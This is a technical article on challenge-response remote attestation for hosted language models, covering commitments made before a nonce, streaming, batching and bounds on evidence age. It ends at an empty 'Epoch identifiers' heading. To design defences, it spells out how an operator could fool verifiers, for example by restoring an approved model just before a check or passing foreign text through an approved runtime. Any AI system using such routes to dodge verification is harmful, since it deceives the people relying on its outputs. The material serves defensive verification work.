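# Challenge-response attestation of an AI system's state after it has produced an output

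## Remote attestation and the state behind a model's output

Remote attestation is a family of procedures in which a computer gives another computer checkable evidence about the software it is running. In the challenge-response form, the checking party first sends a fresh random number, which the machine must incorporate into its protected reply, so a recording of an earlier good reply is useless. Attestation is usually used to control access. For example, a network admits a laptop, or a server hands over a decryption key, once the reply looks right. With an AI service, the checking party can also send the challenge after a model has produced an output and before anyone relies on it, so that the reply serves as evidence about the system behind that output.

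A user who sends a prompt to a remote model normally has only the provider's word for which system produced the reply. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what the provider may serve in place of the advertised model: a smaller model of the same family, a quantized copy (the same weights at lower precision, which saves memory), a fine-tuned variant, or a different model altogether. The motive can be profit or load balancing when demand is high.

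The problem looks serious among resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three popular services that sell unofficial access to well-known models. They found that 11 of the 24 endpoints tested (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check. On a medical benchmark, the product sold as Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37%, while Google's own service scored 83.82%. They caution that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, of which model is behind an endpoint, and that a pass in one measurement window does not cover later requests. Results from three grey-market resellers are also weak evidence about official providers.

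Users can often detect crude model substitutions from the text alone. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when they trained the same kind of classifier to separate four models from their own quantized copies, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.65%, about the same as guessing. Comparing outputs word for word also failed, because the text from commercial services never exactly matched the text from the same open models run locally, even over 100 prompts with random sampling switched off. A provider who recognises test prompts can also send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

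This explains the interest in examining the machine. Cai and colleagues regard protected hardware as the most robust defence against substitution in software, but it makes the user depend on the hardware manufacturer's integrity instead of the provider's honesty.

### Basic vocabulary

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string, called a hash, that is typically 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. In remote attestation, a measurement is a hash of code, configuration or data, recorded where software cannot change it without being detected.

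A measurement is useful only when compared with a reference value, which is the measurement the checking party expects from an approved system. Somebody must have computed that value beforehand from a copy of the approved software. The user of a proprietary model will never see the weights, so a match shows only that the machine holds the file whose hash the provider published.

A digital signature, made with a private key, lets anyone with the matching public key check who signed a message and whether it has changed since. A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job with a single secret key that both sides share. A nonce is an unpredictable random number used as the challenge. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a machine, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change the code and memory inside it.

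Evidence is the signed set of statements that a machine sends about its own state. When the signing key is in protected hardware, the evidence is called a quote. A quote contains measurements and a small field called the report data, which the caller fills in and can use for the nonce.

### The three roles

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, defines the standard names for the three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide what to do. For a hosted model, the attester would be the server that runs it, and the relying party would be the user or a program about to act on the output. The verifier could be an auditor or software on the user's laptop.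 RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several roles, so a model provider could also run the verifier, in which case the user would largely have to trust the provider.

The attester is further divided into an attesting environment, which collects and signs the statements, and a target environment, which the statements describe. Much of the security depends on isolating the two from each other, because software that could sign statements about itself could sign false ones. In practice, the environments often form a chain. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel before starting that, and so on. Each measurement describes a component at the moment it is loaded.

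The RFC describes two ways for a relying party to get an attestation result. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which returns a result. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and can show it to any number of relying parties, possibly from a cache. Caching is convenient for admission to a network but poorly suited to a question about one output, because the cached result may be older than the output.

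### A minimal exchange

The simplest complete example comes from much smaller machines. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe attestation for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, the sort of chip that sits in a sensor. It goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a random challenge and sends it to the device.
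2. The device computes H = MAC_K(challenge || memory). Here K is a secret key, "memory" is the entire content of the attested memory range, and || means that one string follows the other.
3. The device returns H.
4. The verifier holds K and a copy of the expected memory content. It computes the same function over the challenge and that copy, and accepts if the two values agree.

Without the challenge, a device could compute H once while clean, store it, and return it forever. If ordinary software could read K, malware could keep a clean copy of the program elsewhere and compute H over that copy. The memory also must not change during the computation, or malware could move from the part not yet read into the part already read. VRASED, the design on which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues build, therefore blocks changes to the attested range once the computation has begun.

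One difference between attesting a sensor and attesting an AI server is the kind of key needed. With a MAC, anyone who can check a reply can also forge one. That is acceptable between one owner and one device, but a public service with many users needs signatures instead.

The other is size. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, about two million times the microcontroller's memory. Hashing all of it for every challenge would be slow, and larger machines generally sign measurements that they made earlier. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, describes an attester that generates statements as it boots and runs, then selects and signs statements when a request with a nonce arrives. A correct nonce therefore proves that the signing took place after the challenge, but the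 signed values can be much older. RFC 9334 also notes this, giving the example of boot-time values that are stored until a nonce arrives. The draft allows, but does not require, the nonce to also signal the attester to discard stored statements and collect new ones. A launch measurement dates from the start of the protected environment, while a runtime measurement is added or repeated as the system runs. Which of these a verifier gets depends on the hardware.

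### What determines an output

In the sensor example, the attestation covers only program memory. This is reasonable because those chips cannot execute code from data memory, so any malware has to be in the memory being measured. For a language model, measuring only program memory would leave out a lot, because much of what determines the next word is data, some of which changes many times a second. A model's execution state, meaning everything in the running system that determines its output, includes at least the following.

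| Part of the state | What it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | The model's parameters, and small add-on sets of parameters that specialise it | At loading; some servers swap adapters between requests |
| Inference code | The program that runs the model, with its libraries and compiler | At start, or with a new deployment |
| Drivers and firmware | Low-level software for the processors | At boot or update; can differ between machines in one fleet |
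| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's text | With any product update, or with each request |
| Decoding settings | Temperature and other rules for choosing a token from the model's probabilities | With each request |
| Random-number state | The position of the generator that drives sampling | With each sampled token |
| Cached attention data | Intermediate results for earlier tokens, kept to avoid repeated work | With each token |
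| Other requests in the batch | Other users' prompts that the processor handles at the same time | From step to step |

Most recorded failures have occurred outside the weights, although the weights get most of the attention. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. None involved a change of weights, so a measurement of the weights would have matched the expected value throughout. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different context length. Another, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The third was a compiler bug that made the token-selection step return wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before or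 after it and whether debugging tools were on.

Some changes happen outside the inference servers. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default effort setting, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a system-prompt instruction to be brief. By removing lines from the prompt one at a time, the company linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation. It reports that the API and the inference layer were unaffected. If so, evidence about the inference servers alone would have shown no fault while the product gave worse answers.

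Decoding settings and the random seed are easier to specify. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, lists a reference configuration of 16-bit precision, temperature 1.0, two limits on which tokens the sampler may consider, and a fixed seed. It treats a wrong seed or a reduced-precision cache as a misconfiguration that the verifier should catch.

The last item in the table, other users' prompts, can affect an answer because of rounding. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the number of prompts in a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Different GPU models, driver versions and library updates can also change the low-level arithmetic, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). The difference is usually harmless, but when two candidate tokens are nearly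 tied, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on different preceding text.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much a model's output varies with hardware and batch size. They ran four models with random sampling off in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations, and answer length varied by around 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both figures fell to zero. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one run but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which changed the chosen word from "know" to "have".

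Sources disagree somewhat over which mechanism matters most in practice. Yuan and colleagues write that thread scheduling determines the order of operations. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that a typical pass through a model has little of that kind of randomness, and that the variation comes from server load, which changes the batch size. Either way, two servers with identical measurements can give different answers to the same prompt even when their operators are honest.

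Weights, code, drivers and firmware normally stay the same between deployments, so they are the natural things to measure at launch. The prompt and settings arrive with each request, and the random-number state, cache and batch change as the model generates, so a launch measurement cannot include them. At best, approved code can record them as it runs, and the record is then only as trustworthy as that code. Privileged software may also be able to overwrite the weights once they are in memory, unless something in the system prevents it.

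### Three different claims

A valid reply to a challenge can support three claims that people often confuse: that the machine started correctly, that it is in an approved state now, and that it was in that state while producing the output. A relying party deciding whether to use the output cares about the third claim, but attestation systems mostly provide evidence for the first two.

An intruder or an operator can change a running system, so a correct start does not guarantee that its present state is correct. A check of the present state is also weaker evidence about the past than it seems. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that a measurement in the designs they examine provides no information about the device before that measurement or between two measurements. In their example, someone alters the software of a smart-city electricity sensor so that it reports false readings, then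 restores the approved program just before the scheduled check. The attacker need not know the schedule, because the malware can watch the network for a request and erase itself when it detects one. Similarly, an operator serving a model could answer prompts with a quantized copy and load the full model when a challenge arrives. The checks at startup and at the challenge would both pass, even though the quantized copy produced the output.

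RFC 9334 warns of a race condition in which the attester's state changes immediately after it produces evidence. This is a natural concern when attestation is used to decide whether to admit a system, because the risky behaviour comes after the check. When the output comes first, the state could instead change between the output and the check, and a faster reply from the verifier does not shorten that interval.

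Even a verifier who knew one machine's complete history would still need to establish that the output came from that machine. A mismatch can easily occur without any dishonesty, as Anthropic's routing fault shows. In its worst hour, on 31 August 2025, the fault sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong pool of servers. A verifier who challenged a correctly configured server during that hour could have received valid evidence that the server was in an approved state, even if that server had never processed the user's prompt.

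## How a challenge is issued after the output is fixed

Suppose a company uses a hosted model to prepare payments, and the model has just written an instruction to pay a supplier 4,000 euros. The instruction is a candidate output, which means it is complete but nobody has released it or acted on it. Before it pays, the company wants evidence that the approved model wrote this text on an approved machine in response to the company's request.

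In a late challenge, the machine commits to its output text before it receives the random number it must answer. In the steps below, the runtime is the software inside the trusted execution environment that runs the model and requests quotes from the hardware.

1. The company sends its request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. The runtime created the key pair for this session there, and the private key never leaves.
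2. The runtime generates the output up to the last token and holds it back.
3. The runtime picks a random string, called a salt, and computes C = hash(salt || output). It sends C, the output commitment, to the verifier.
4. The verifier stores C. Only then does it pick a nonce N and send it to the runtime.
5. The runtime computes D = hash(N || hash(request) || C || hash(session public key)) and asks for a quote with D as the report data. The hardware signs D together with the measurements.
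6. The runtime sends the quote to the verifier.
7. The verifier computes D for itself, using its own copies of N and C and taking the request hash and session key from the company. It compares the result with the report data, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
8. If everything agrees, the verifier approves C. The runtime sends the output and the salt to the company, which hashes them and checks that the result is C.

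The report data field is small, so the runtime combines N, C, the request hash and the session key into one hash. Without N, the operator could replay an old quote. Without C, the quote would cover only the machine, and the operator could attach any text to it. Without the request hash, the operator could ask the approved model a rigged question and present the answer as a reply to the company's question. The session key lets the company confirm that it is connected to the environment that signed the quote, provided that the private key has stayed inside that environment.

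The salt prevents others from working out a short output from its hash. If a model answers only "approve" or "reject", anyone who sees an unsalted hash can hash both words and learn the answer before its release. If the company does not mind seeing the text before the check, the runtime can send the text itself in step 3 and the verifier can hash it, which establishes the order of events equally well.

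The request hash has to cover everything the model received, including the system prompt and the decoding settings. Some interfaces also let a caller write the beginning of the model's reply. If the hash left out this text, an operator could write nearly the whole payment instruction, let the approved model add the last word, and obtain a valid quote for the result.

### How the exchange fits the IETF model

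Steps 4 to 7 are ordinary challenge-response attestation, as Birkholz and colleagues describe it in their Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on interaction models. Along with the nonce, the verifier may send a list of signing keys and a selection of claims (statements about the attester's state). The attester may add a log of the events behind the signed claims.

That sequence has no message for an output, a commitment or a release. Birkholz and colleagues exclude from the draft's scope exchanges that a relying party triggers and anything that happens after the verifier issues its result. A late challenge therefore needs its own specification for how it is triggered and what follows the result. Their examples concern evidence about how a machine booted, although the draft does not exclude evidence about running software.

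Several of the draft's rules are still useful here. The verifier normally generates the nonce, but a relying party may do so instead. In the payment example, the company should probably pick N itself if the model provider runs the verifier, because a nonce proves the order of events only to someone who knows when it was created. An attester may also decline to supply some of the requested claims, so a verifier that asks for a measurement of the weights must check that the reply contains one. When results travel through a message broker, Birkholz and colleagues require each result to be linked to its nonce, so that nobody can attach a good result to the wrong request. In a late challenge, the result should also identify C.

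The draft also describes a mode in which the attester sends updates without waiting for a challenge. In that mode, the attester must report every change it detects, even if the value has since returned to what it was. The challenge-response mode has no such rule, so an operator could swap the model, restore it before the challenge, and report only the restored state without breaking that mode's rules.

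The draft is still changing. In December 2025, Birkholz and colleagues were planning an informational document, and one member of the working group strongly objected to advancing it until they had dealt with specific issues. The revision of 28 October 2026 is meant to become a standard and is in the group's last round of comments. It adds a section on nonces and similar freshness values as standalone messages. It keeps the April definition of an attestation nonce and the same limits on scope, so it does not supply the missing steps for outputs.

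### Three orders for the nonce and the quote

A designer can put the quote before the prompt, send the nonce before generation and sign afterwards, or send the nonce after the commitment.

| Order | What the quote can cover | What it shows about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Quote before the prompt | Nonce and session key | Signing came before the request and the output |
| Nonce before generation | Nonce, request, output and session key | Signing came after the output was complete |
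| Nonce after the commitment | Nonce, request, output and session key | Signing came after the output was complete and after the verifier had its commitment |

Quoting before the prompt protects the prompt, because the company learns which software will read its request before sending it. A late challenge cannot offer this protection. One early quote can also serve a long session with thousands of requests. But it cannot contain any reference to the output. It is linked to the output only by the session key, which shows that the text came from whatever software held the private key at the time. A service can both quote at the start and challenge at the end, and one that handles confidential requests would have reason to do so.

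When the nonce comes before generation, the runtime finishes the output and then obtains a quote that includes the output's hash. Nobody can compute the hash of a text before it exists or, in practice, find a different text that matches a hash already signed. The output hash alone therefore proves that signing followed the output, whether the nonce came early, late or not at all.

A late nonce also shows that signing followed the verifier's receipt of the commitment C, because the verifier creates the nonce N after receiving C and the quote contains N. Suppose a research agent receives a request and a nonce at 10:00 and delivers its report, with a quote, at 10:40. The verifier knows that signing took place within those 40 minutes and after the report was complete. The agent might have finished and signed at 10:05, and the operator might have held the report for the other 35 minutes. If the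 verifier instead receives a commitment at 10:40 and then sends the nonce, it knows from its own clock that signing took place after 10:40. Time limits determine how small the remaining interval can be.

This only frees the verifier from depending on the operator to sign promptly. A quote from 10:05 could even be better evidence of which machine state produced the report than one from 10:40, because it is closer to the generation.

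Sending the nonce after the output is fixed also forces the operator to choose one answer before seeing the challenge. If the nonce came first, the operator could generate twenty answers, obtain a valid quote for each under that nonce, and decide later which to deliver. Even with a late nonce, the operator can generate twenty answers and discard nineteen before committing, unless the approved software prevents that, so the protection covers only what happens after the commitment.

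Another advantage is that the operator cannot tell in advance which outputs the verifier will check. If a nonce is attached to a request, the operator can single out that request for special treatment, as it could with a recognisable test prompt. With late nonces, the verifier can collect a commitment for every output and challenge a random few. Suppose an operator substitutes a cheaper model in a fraction f of cases, the verifier challenges a fraction q, and every challenge to a substituted output fails. The chance that the operator goes undetected over n outputs is (1 − fq)^n. With substitution in 10% of cases and challenges to 1% of outputs, that is about 37% after 1,000 outputs and 0.7% after 5,000. Such spot checks would discourage routine cheating, but they are a poor defence for a single large payment, which needs its own challenge.

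Issuing a challenge after the output is fixed requires an extra exchange of messages, and the environment must keep running until it has responded. If the operator shuts the environment down as soon as the text is complete, it can't respond to a challenge.

### From a quote to an author

It is tempting to go straight from "this quote contains the hash of this text" to "the measured software produced this text". The full inference is longer:

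1. The signature is valid, so genuine hardware signed the quote, unless somebody has extracted its key.
2. The measurements match the reference values, so the environment started with approved software and, if nothing has altered it since, is still running it.
3. The report data equals D, so something in the environment asked for a quote containing D.
4. Only the approved software can ask for quotes there, so the approved software asked for this one.
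5. The approved software asks for such a quote only when it has generated the text itself, from this request and with the approved model. So the text came from that model.

A verifier can check the signature, measurements and report data by examining the quote. The machine's configuration determines whether another program can also request quotes. The claim in step 5 is about how the code behaves, which the verifier cannot learn from any field of the quote.

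The assumption that the runtime hashes only its own model's output can easily be false. A runtime may accept finished text from other programs, hash it, request the quote and deliver the text to the user. A developer might have built it that way so that a separate filter could clean up the model's answers. An operator can then write the payment instruction with a cheap model on another machine and submit it through the same interface. The protected environment still contains the approved runtime and the full model, so its measurements are correct. The runtime computes C from the foreign text, receives N and returns a valid quote. The session key and the late nonce do not prevent this, because the runtime sends the foreign text over the protected connection and answers the nonce as usual.

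A quote that covers a value supplied from outside has the same weakness. The sample message format at the end of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues has one field for arbitrary data, the nonce. A verifier could compute D itself and send it as the nonce. The reply would prove that the machine had signed D, but the machine would have signed any other value sent in that field.

The verifier must therefore know what the measured code does. One way is to read the published source code and check that building it reproduces the reference measurement. Most users would have to trust an auditor who had done this. The auditor would need to confirm that the runtime computes C from the text its own model has just generated, and that no other code path reaches the function that requests quotes. This is much less work than auditing the whole inference program, though a fault elsewhere in the program could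 still let an attacker reach that function.

A late challenge also requires the runtime to keep a record of what it has generated. Without one, it has to take the text from somewhere else when the nonce arrives, and step 5 fails again. The runtime can store just the commitments, which are 32 bytes each, so a million of them take up 32 megabytes. It can then answer a challenge about a commitment even if it no longer has the text. The runtime must keep the commitments where the operator cannot add entries.

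*Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) describes a similar gap. According to the paper, current attestation frameworks establish that a system is trustworthy at some point in time, but do not address whether it performed a claimed action. The paper proposes a separate execution receipt for that purpose. But if the same runtime writes the receipt, the reader again has to know when that runtime will write one.

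### Holding the output or sending evidence with it

In the sequence above, the output is withheld until the verifier approves it. A provider could instead send the text immediately and supply the quote alongside it or a moment later. The user then waits no longer than usual, and a broken verifier does not stop the service. Inference receipts, signed records that link a response to an attested environment, fit this arrangement.

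One drawback is that the recipient may act on the text before checking the evidence. A person reading a summary can usually wait a second or correct a mistake later, but a program that forwards payment instructions to a bank may have sent the money before the check fails.

Das (2026), in *Beyond Attestation*, argues that a service should withhold a sensitive result if a required check fails, a rule he states as "Computation is not authority to release". He points out that a missing receipt does not by itself stop the service from returning the result to the caller. Someone who examines the receipts later may find the gap, but by then the caller already has the result.

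That argument is strongest for secrets, Das's main subject. His draft concerns model data that is richer than ordinary answers, such as full probability distributions and internal activations, which help others copy the model. The harm is done once an unauthorised person receives this data, so the check must take place on the provider's side.

In the payment example, by contrast, the company is allowed to see the instruction and only wants to avoid acting on a false one. Its own software can receive the text and the quote together and hold the payment until the quote has been checked. This protects the company just as well as a gate at the provider would, without the company having to trust the provider to operate one. It works only if every program that could send the payment waits for the check.

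A user could also combine the two arrangements: the provider sends routine evidence with every output, and the user issues a late challenge when that evidence is not enough for a given decision. Standard message formats do little to support this so far. According to a draft on evidence challenges, posted with the IETF (2026) in August, formats for receipts and attestations do not define the live exchange that should follow when a relying party finds the evidence insufficient.

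### Permission to release

An attestation quote can be valid even when the output is wrong. If the approved model misreads an invoice and writes the wrong account number, the evidence about the machine will still be correct, but the payment will be a mistake. The decision to release an output therefore needs its own rules, with the attestation result as one input.

Das uses separate protected objects for attestation and for permission to release an output. The attestation result shows that the environment contains a working release-control mechanism. The release authority permits one output, or a narrowly defined class of outputs, to go to a particular destination. The system treats a sensitive output as a "Candidate Release", which nobody outside can use yet. Protected software checks the policy and reserves one unit of the recipient's allowance. At the exit, which Das calls the "Finality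 Sink", the system checks that the authority matches the output and keeps the output inside if it doesn't.

Das gives the example of a partner who may receive at most 100 detailed probability responses. The model may compute a 101st, but the system does not authorize its release. If an attacker restores an old copy of the virtual machine in which the ordinary counter stands at 20, the protected record still stands at 100. Das would attest the platform at the start or periodically, rather than at each release, and make the individual decisions locally, because a practical service cannot wait for a remote exchange on every token. A late challenge for each complete output adds far less overhead than an exchange on every token. It adds more than Das's design, but it produces fresh evidence about the machine for each output.

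*Beyond Attestation* is one person's proposal, not an IETF standard. Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, posted the third revision as an informational draft on 6 September 2026, after filing a patent disclosure on the proposal with the IETF (2026) on 31 August. He acknowledges that an insider who controls the machine enforcing the rules can bypass them, and that a compromised program can do the same by labelling a sensitive result as ordinary, if the protected software trusts the label. The draft usefully distinguishes proof from permission, but the accompanying code is a local Python program with a small database, and Das gives no measurements from a production service or other evidence that the mechanism works at scale.

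*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the next stage, when an AI system's output is a proposed action such as a bank transfer. Its rules, called EBL-Core, start from one candidate action with every relevant detail filled in, so "pay the supplier" is insufficient until it has an amount and a recipient. A decision procedure compares the candidate with the user's recorded intent, two levels of policy and the required evidence. All the required evidence must be valid, and the procedure refuses the action if any of it is missing, expired, unknown or in conflict.

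A contract records a positive decision along with the candidate's hash, the policy versions, the evidence and a period of validity. The decision alone does not authorize anyone to act. Based on the contract, an issuer may create a separate grant, which the payment system redeems when it carries out the transfer. Redemption fails if a policy has changed since the decision, or if somebody has changed the recipient, because that changes the candidate's hash.

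Two of these rules apply directly to a late challenge. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonce does not prevent replay by itself. It distinguishes one instance from another, but something still has to record that the instance has been used. In the payment example, even if the quote is fresh and the verifier's approval of C is genuine, a faulty program could present the approval twice and pay 8,000 euros. The payment system needs a record that changes from "issued" to "consumed" when the approval is first used.

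The other rule is that, when a grant is used, checking it, marking it "consumed" and carrying out the action must behave as one indivisible step. A system that checks the grant and then acts separately does not conform if anything can change in between. If an attestation result were one of the inputs, this rule would stop a payment from going through after the verifier had withdrawn its approval. It would not stop the machine's state from changing after the quote, because the payment system receives only the attestation result.

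Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to redeem the same grant ran at once, and exactly one succeeded. Another 100 trials raced a redemption against a revocation, and all ended in a permitted state. The program also gave the specified results on 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks. The tests kept grants in the memory of one program, so they show that the rules can be implemented but little about how a payment system spread over many machines would behave. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, do not claim that the evidence is true or that an action can occur only through the checked route. Both would have to be established separately, and a challenge issued after the output is fixed could give some support to the evidence about the machine.

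### Streaming and batches

Most chat services show text as the model generates it, which conflicts with a gate that releases only complete outputs. The provider can hold all the text until the end, or it can stream the text and attest the finished output, in which case the user has read it before the check.

One compromise is to divide the output into chunks. While generating the next chunk, the runtime commits to the current one, answers a nonce and releases the chunk. To fix the order, it computes each commitment from the new chunk and the previous commitment, so the last commitment covers the whole text. For example, suppose a 1,000-token answer is generated at 50 tokens a second and each challenge takes half a second. If the runtime holds the complete answer, the user sees nothing for 20.5 seconds. With 100-token chunks, the first text appears after 2.5 seconds and the last words arrive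 at the same time as before, but the runtime must produce ten quotes instead of one.

Das likewise allows a stream of bounded pieces, or one authority for a stream with a fixed maximum size and destination. He warns that a system that checks the authority only once per stream may keep releasing text after that authority is revoked, and he sets no limit on how long this can continue. No scheme can take back a chunk that the user has already read. If the seventh chunk fails its check, the first six may be misleading without their ending. For a proposed action, it is better to wait for the complete instruction, and EBL-Core does not accept a partial one as a candidate.

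In one sense, a "batch" is a group of users' requests that an inference server processes together to make better use of the processor. Das notes that the runtime can still finish, commit to and release each output separately, so this batching need not affect release. But it does affect the numbers the model computes, so the shared batch remains part of the execution state even though none of the hashes in D covers it.

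The runtime can also cover many outputs with a single quote. It computes D for each output, including that output's nonce, and arranges these values in a hash tree. It hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, and puts this top hash in the report data. Each verifier receives the quote and the hashes it needs to recompute the path from its own D to the top. For 1,024 outputs, that is ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Each verifier can still tell that the quote was signed after it issued its nonce, because the nonce is included in the tree. However, the first users in a group must wait for the group to fill, and the approved code must also guarantee that every entry comes from an output of its own model.

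The case is harder when the system produces several alternative answers to one request. If the runtime commits to only one, the operator may already have discarded the others. It could instead commit to the whole set, which would show the verifier how many there were, provided the code cannot leave any out. EBL-Core's basic rules do not allow permission for a set, so somebody must select one final action before the decision procedure begins. Das would allow an authority to cover a class of results if the class has enforceable limits. The stricter rule seems preferable for the payment, because permission for any of several transfers would let the recipient be chosen after the check.

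## How the age of the evidence is bounded

The company in the payment example needs to know how old the quote is and how old the measurements inside it are before it pays. These ages can differ by days.

### The two bounds

In an appendix to RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues name the events of an attestation and write time(X) for the moment when event X happens. Four of these events are enough for the basic bounds:

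- VG, value generated: the attester creates a value that will appear in its evidence, such as the hash of a program.
- NS, nonce sent: the verifier sends the nonce.
- EG, evidence generation: the attester assembles its claims into signed evidence.
- RG, result generation: the verifier appraises the evidence and produces a result.

The age of the evidence at appraisal is time(RG) − time(EG). The verifier cannot calculate this directly, because EG happens on the other machine, whose clock may be wrong. However, the evidence contains the nonce, which nobody could have predicted, so EG must come after NS. It follows that

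time(RG) − time(EG) ≤ time(RG) − time(NS).

Both times on the right come from the verifier's clock, so the attester's clock can be hours wrong, or missing, without affecting the bound. An operator who delays the reply only makes the evidence look older.

The age of a measured value has a second part, the time for which the value existed before the attester signed it:

time(RG) − time(VG) ≤ [time(RG) − time(NS)] + [time(EG) − time(VG)].

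The second bracket is the difference between two readings of the attester's clock, so an incorrect date cancels out. A small error in the clock's speed hardly matters, since a clock that is off by 50 parts per million gains or loses about 39 seconds in nine days. But the attester reports this difference itself, and Birkholz and colleagues allow the verifier to use the sum only if it has decided to trust the attester's report. If the operator's own software supplies the figure, it can report a difference of one second however old the value is.

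The reported age of a value can be too low even when the attester reports it honestly. If an attester does not know how long it has held a value, VG is the moment when it created the claim containing its copy of the value. A program could thus read a nine-day-old hash from a register, copy it into a new claim and truthfully report an age of a few milliseconds.

The nonce also gives only one bound for all the claims in a quote. A quote might contain a firmware hash from the last boot, an adapter hash from this morning and an output commitment from the last second. The verifier learns that the machine signed all three after NS, but not when each one originated.

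### A worked timeline

The times in this example are invented. The company runs its own verifier, so all the times come from the same clock. They are given in milliseconds relative to the arrival of the commitment.

| Time (ms) | Event |
|---|---|
| −12,000 | The company sends its request with a first nonce, N1 |
| 0 | The verifier receives the output commitment, C |
| 5 | The verifier sends a second nonce, N2 |
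| 245 | The verifier appraises the evidence |
| 260 | The runtime releases the output |

The evidence is at most 245 − 5 = 240 ms old at appraisal and at most 260 − 5 = 255 ms old at release. If the payment then waits two hours for a manager's approval, the evidence will be two hours old when the money is sent, so the company should apply its age limit at that point.

Suppose the quote contains only a launch measurement and the protected environment started nine days ago. The quote is fresh, at most 240 ms old, but the measured value could be as old as nine days plus 240 ms, or 777,600,240 ms.

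A new measurement in response to N2 would still come at least 5 ms after the last token, since the text was complete before time 0. If generation began after the request, the measurement could come up to 12,245 ms after the first token.

The first nonce, N1, can date the commitment only if the commitment includes it. The earlier formula, hash(salt || output), does not. If the runtime instead computes C = hash(N1 || salt || output), it must do so after the verifier issues N1 at −12,000 ms and before the verifier has C at 0, so C must date from those 12 seconds.

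The tokens could still be older. An operator who expected the company to pay this supplier on the first of the month could have prepared the text the night before and hashed it with N1 when the request arrived. To rule this out, the approved code must commit only to text it generated after receiving N1, and an auditor has to check that it does. A detail the operator could not have guessed, such as a new invoice number, would also show that at least the part of the text containing it is recent.

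### A quote on each side of the generation

If the company demands a quote in response to N1 before sending the request, it has one quote from before the generation and another from after it. If the runtime makes a new measurement for each quote, the two measurements enclose the generation and, with the times above, are at most 245 + 12,000 = 12,245 ms apart. This requires one more exchange of messages before the model can start. Even if the two measurements match, somebody could have changed the system and changed it back between them.

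If both quotes only repeat the launch measurement, the second adds little about the software, but it can help show that the machine did not restart. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores measurements and signs quotes. Every quote from a TPM 2.0 includes a clock value in milliseconds, a count of resets, a count of restarts and a flag. The clock advances only while the chip has power. After a sudden power loss it may go back slightly, and the flag shows whether the chip might already have reported a later value.

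If the two quotes come from the same chip, their reset and restart counts match, and the chip's clock advanced by about as much as the verifier's, then the chip did not restart between them. Software can add measurements to most of the chip's registers but cannot erase them without a restart, so if those registers are unchanged, nobody recorded a new measurement in them between the quotes, though the system could still have changed in ways that nobody measured.

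The chip's clock shows when the quote was made, not when the measurements in it were taken. If a quote from last week has the same counts and boot measurements as today's, those measurements are at least a week old.

### Timestamps instead of nonces

With a timestamp, the verifier doesn't have to send anything. The attester signs its current time together with its claims, and the verifier checks that time(RG) − time(EG) is below a threshold. The two times now come from different clocks, so the threshold has to allow for the difference between the clocks, called clock skew.

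A verifier that wants to accept all evidence up to age A must allow for clocks that may differ by up to S in either direction. If the attester's clock is slow by S, evidence of age A appears to have age A + S, so the threshold must be at least that high. If the attester's clock is fast by S, evidence appears younger by S, and evidence up to age A + 2S can pass that threshold. With A = 240 ms and S = 500 ms, the verifier might accept evidence 1.24 seconds old.

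That calculation assumes an accurate clock. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many trusted execution environments have no internal clock and therefore cannot trust the time they receive. The operator of a hosted service may control the outside clock, and could set it an hour ahead, obtain signed evidence, and present that evidence an hour later as new.

Unlike with nonces, an attester can attach a separate timestamp to each claim. With a trusted clock, it could therefore date the launch measurement and the signature separately. RFC 9334 also describes a hybrid of the two methods for an attester whose clock is tamper-proof but not synchronised. One nonce exchange determines the offset between the clocks, and any number of timestamped messages can follow. The offset is uncertain by up to the length of that exchange, but a service with thousands of outputs an hour would avoid a round trip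 for nearly all of them.

### Epoch identifiers

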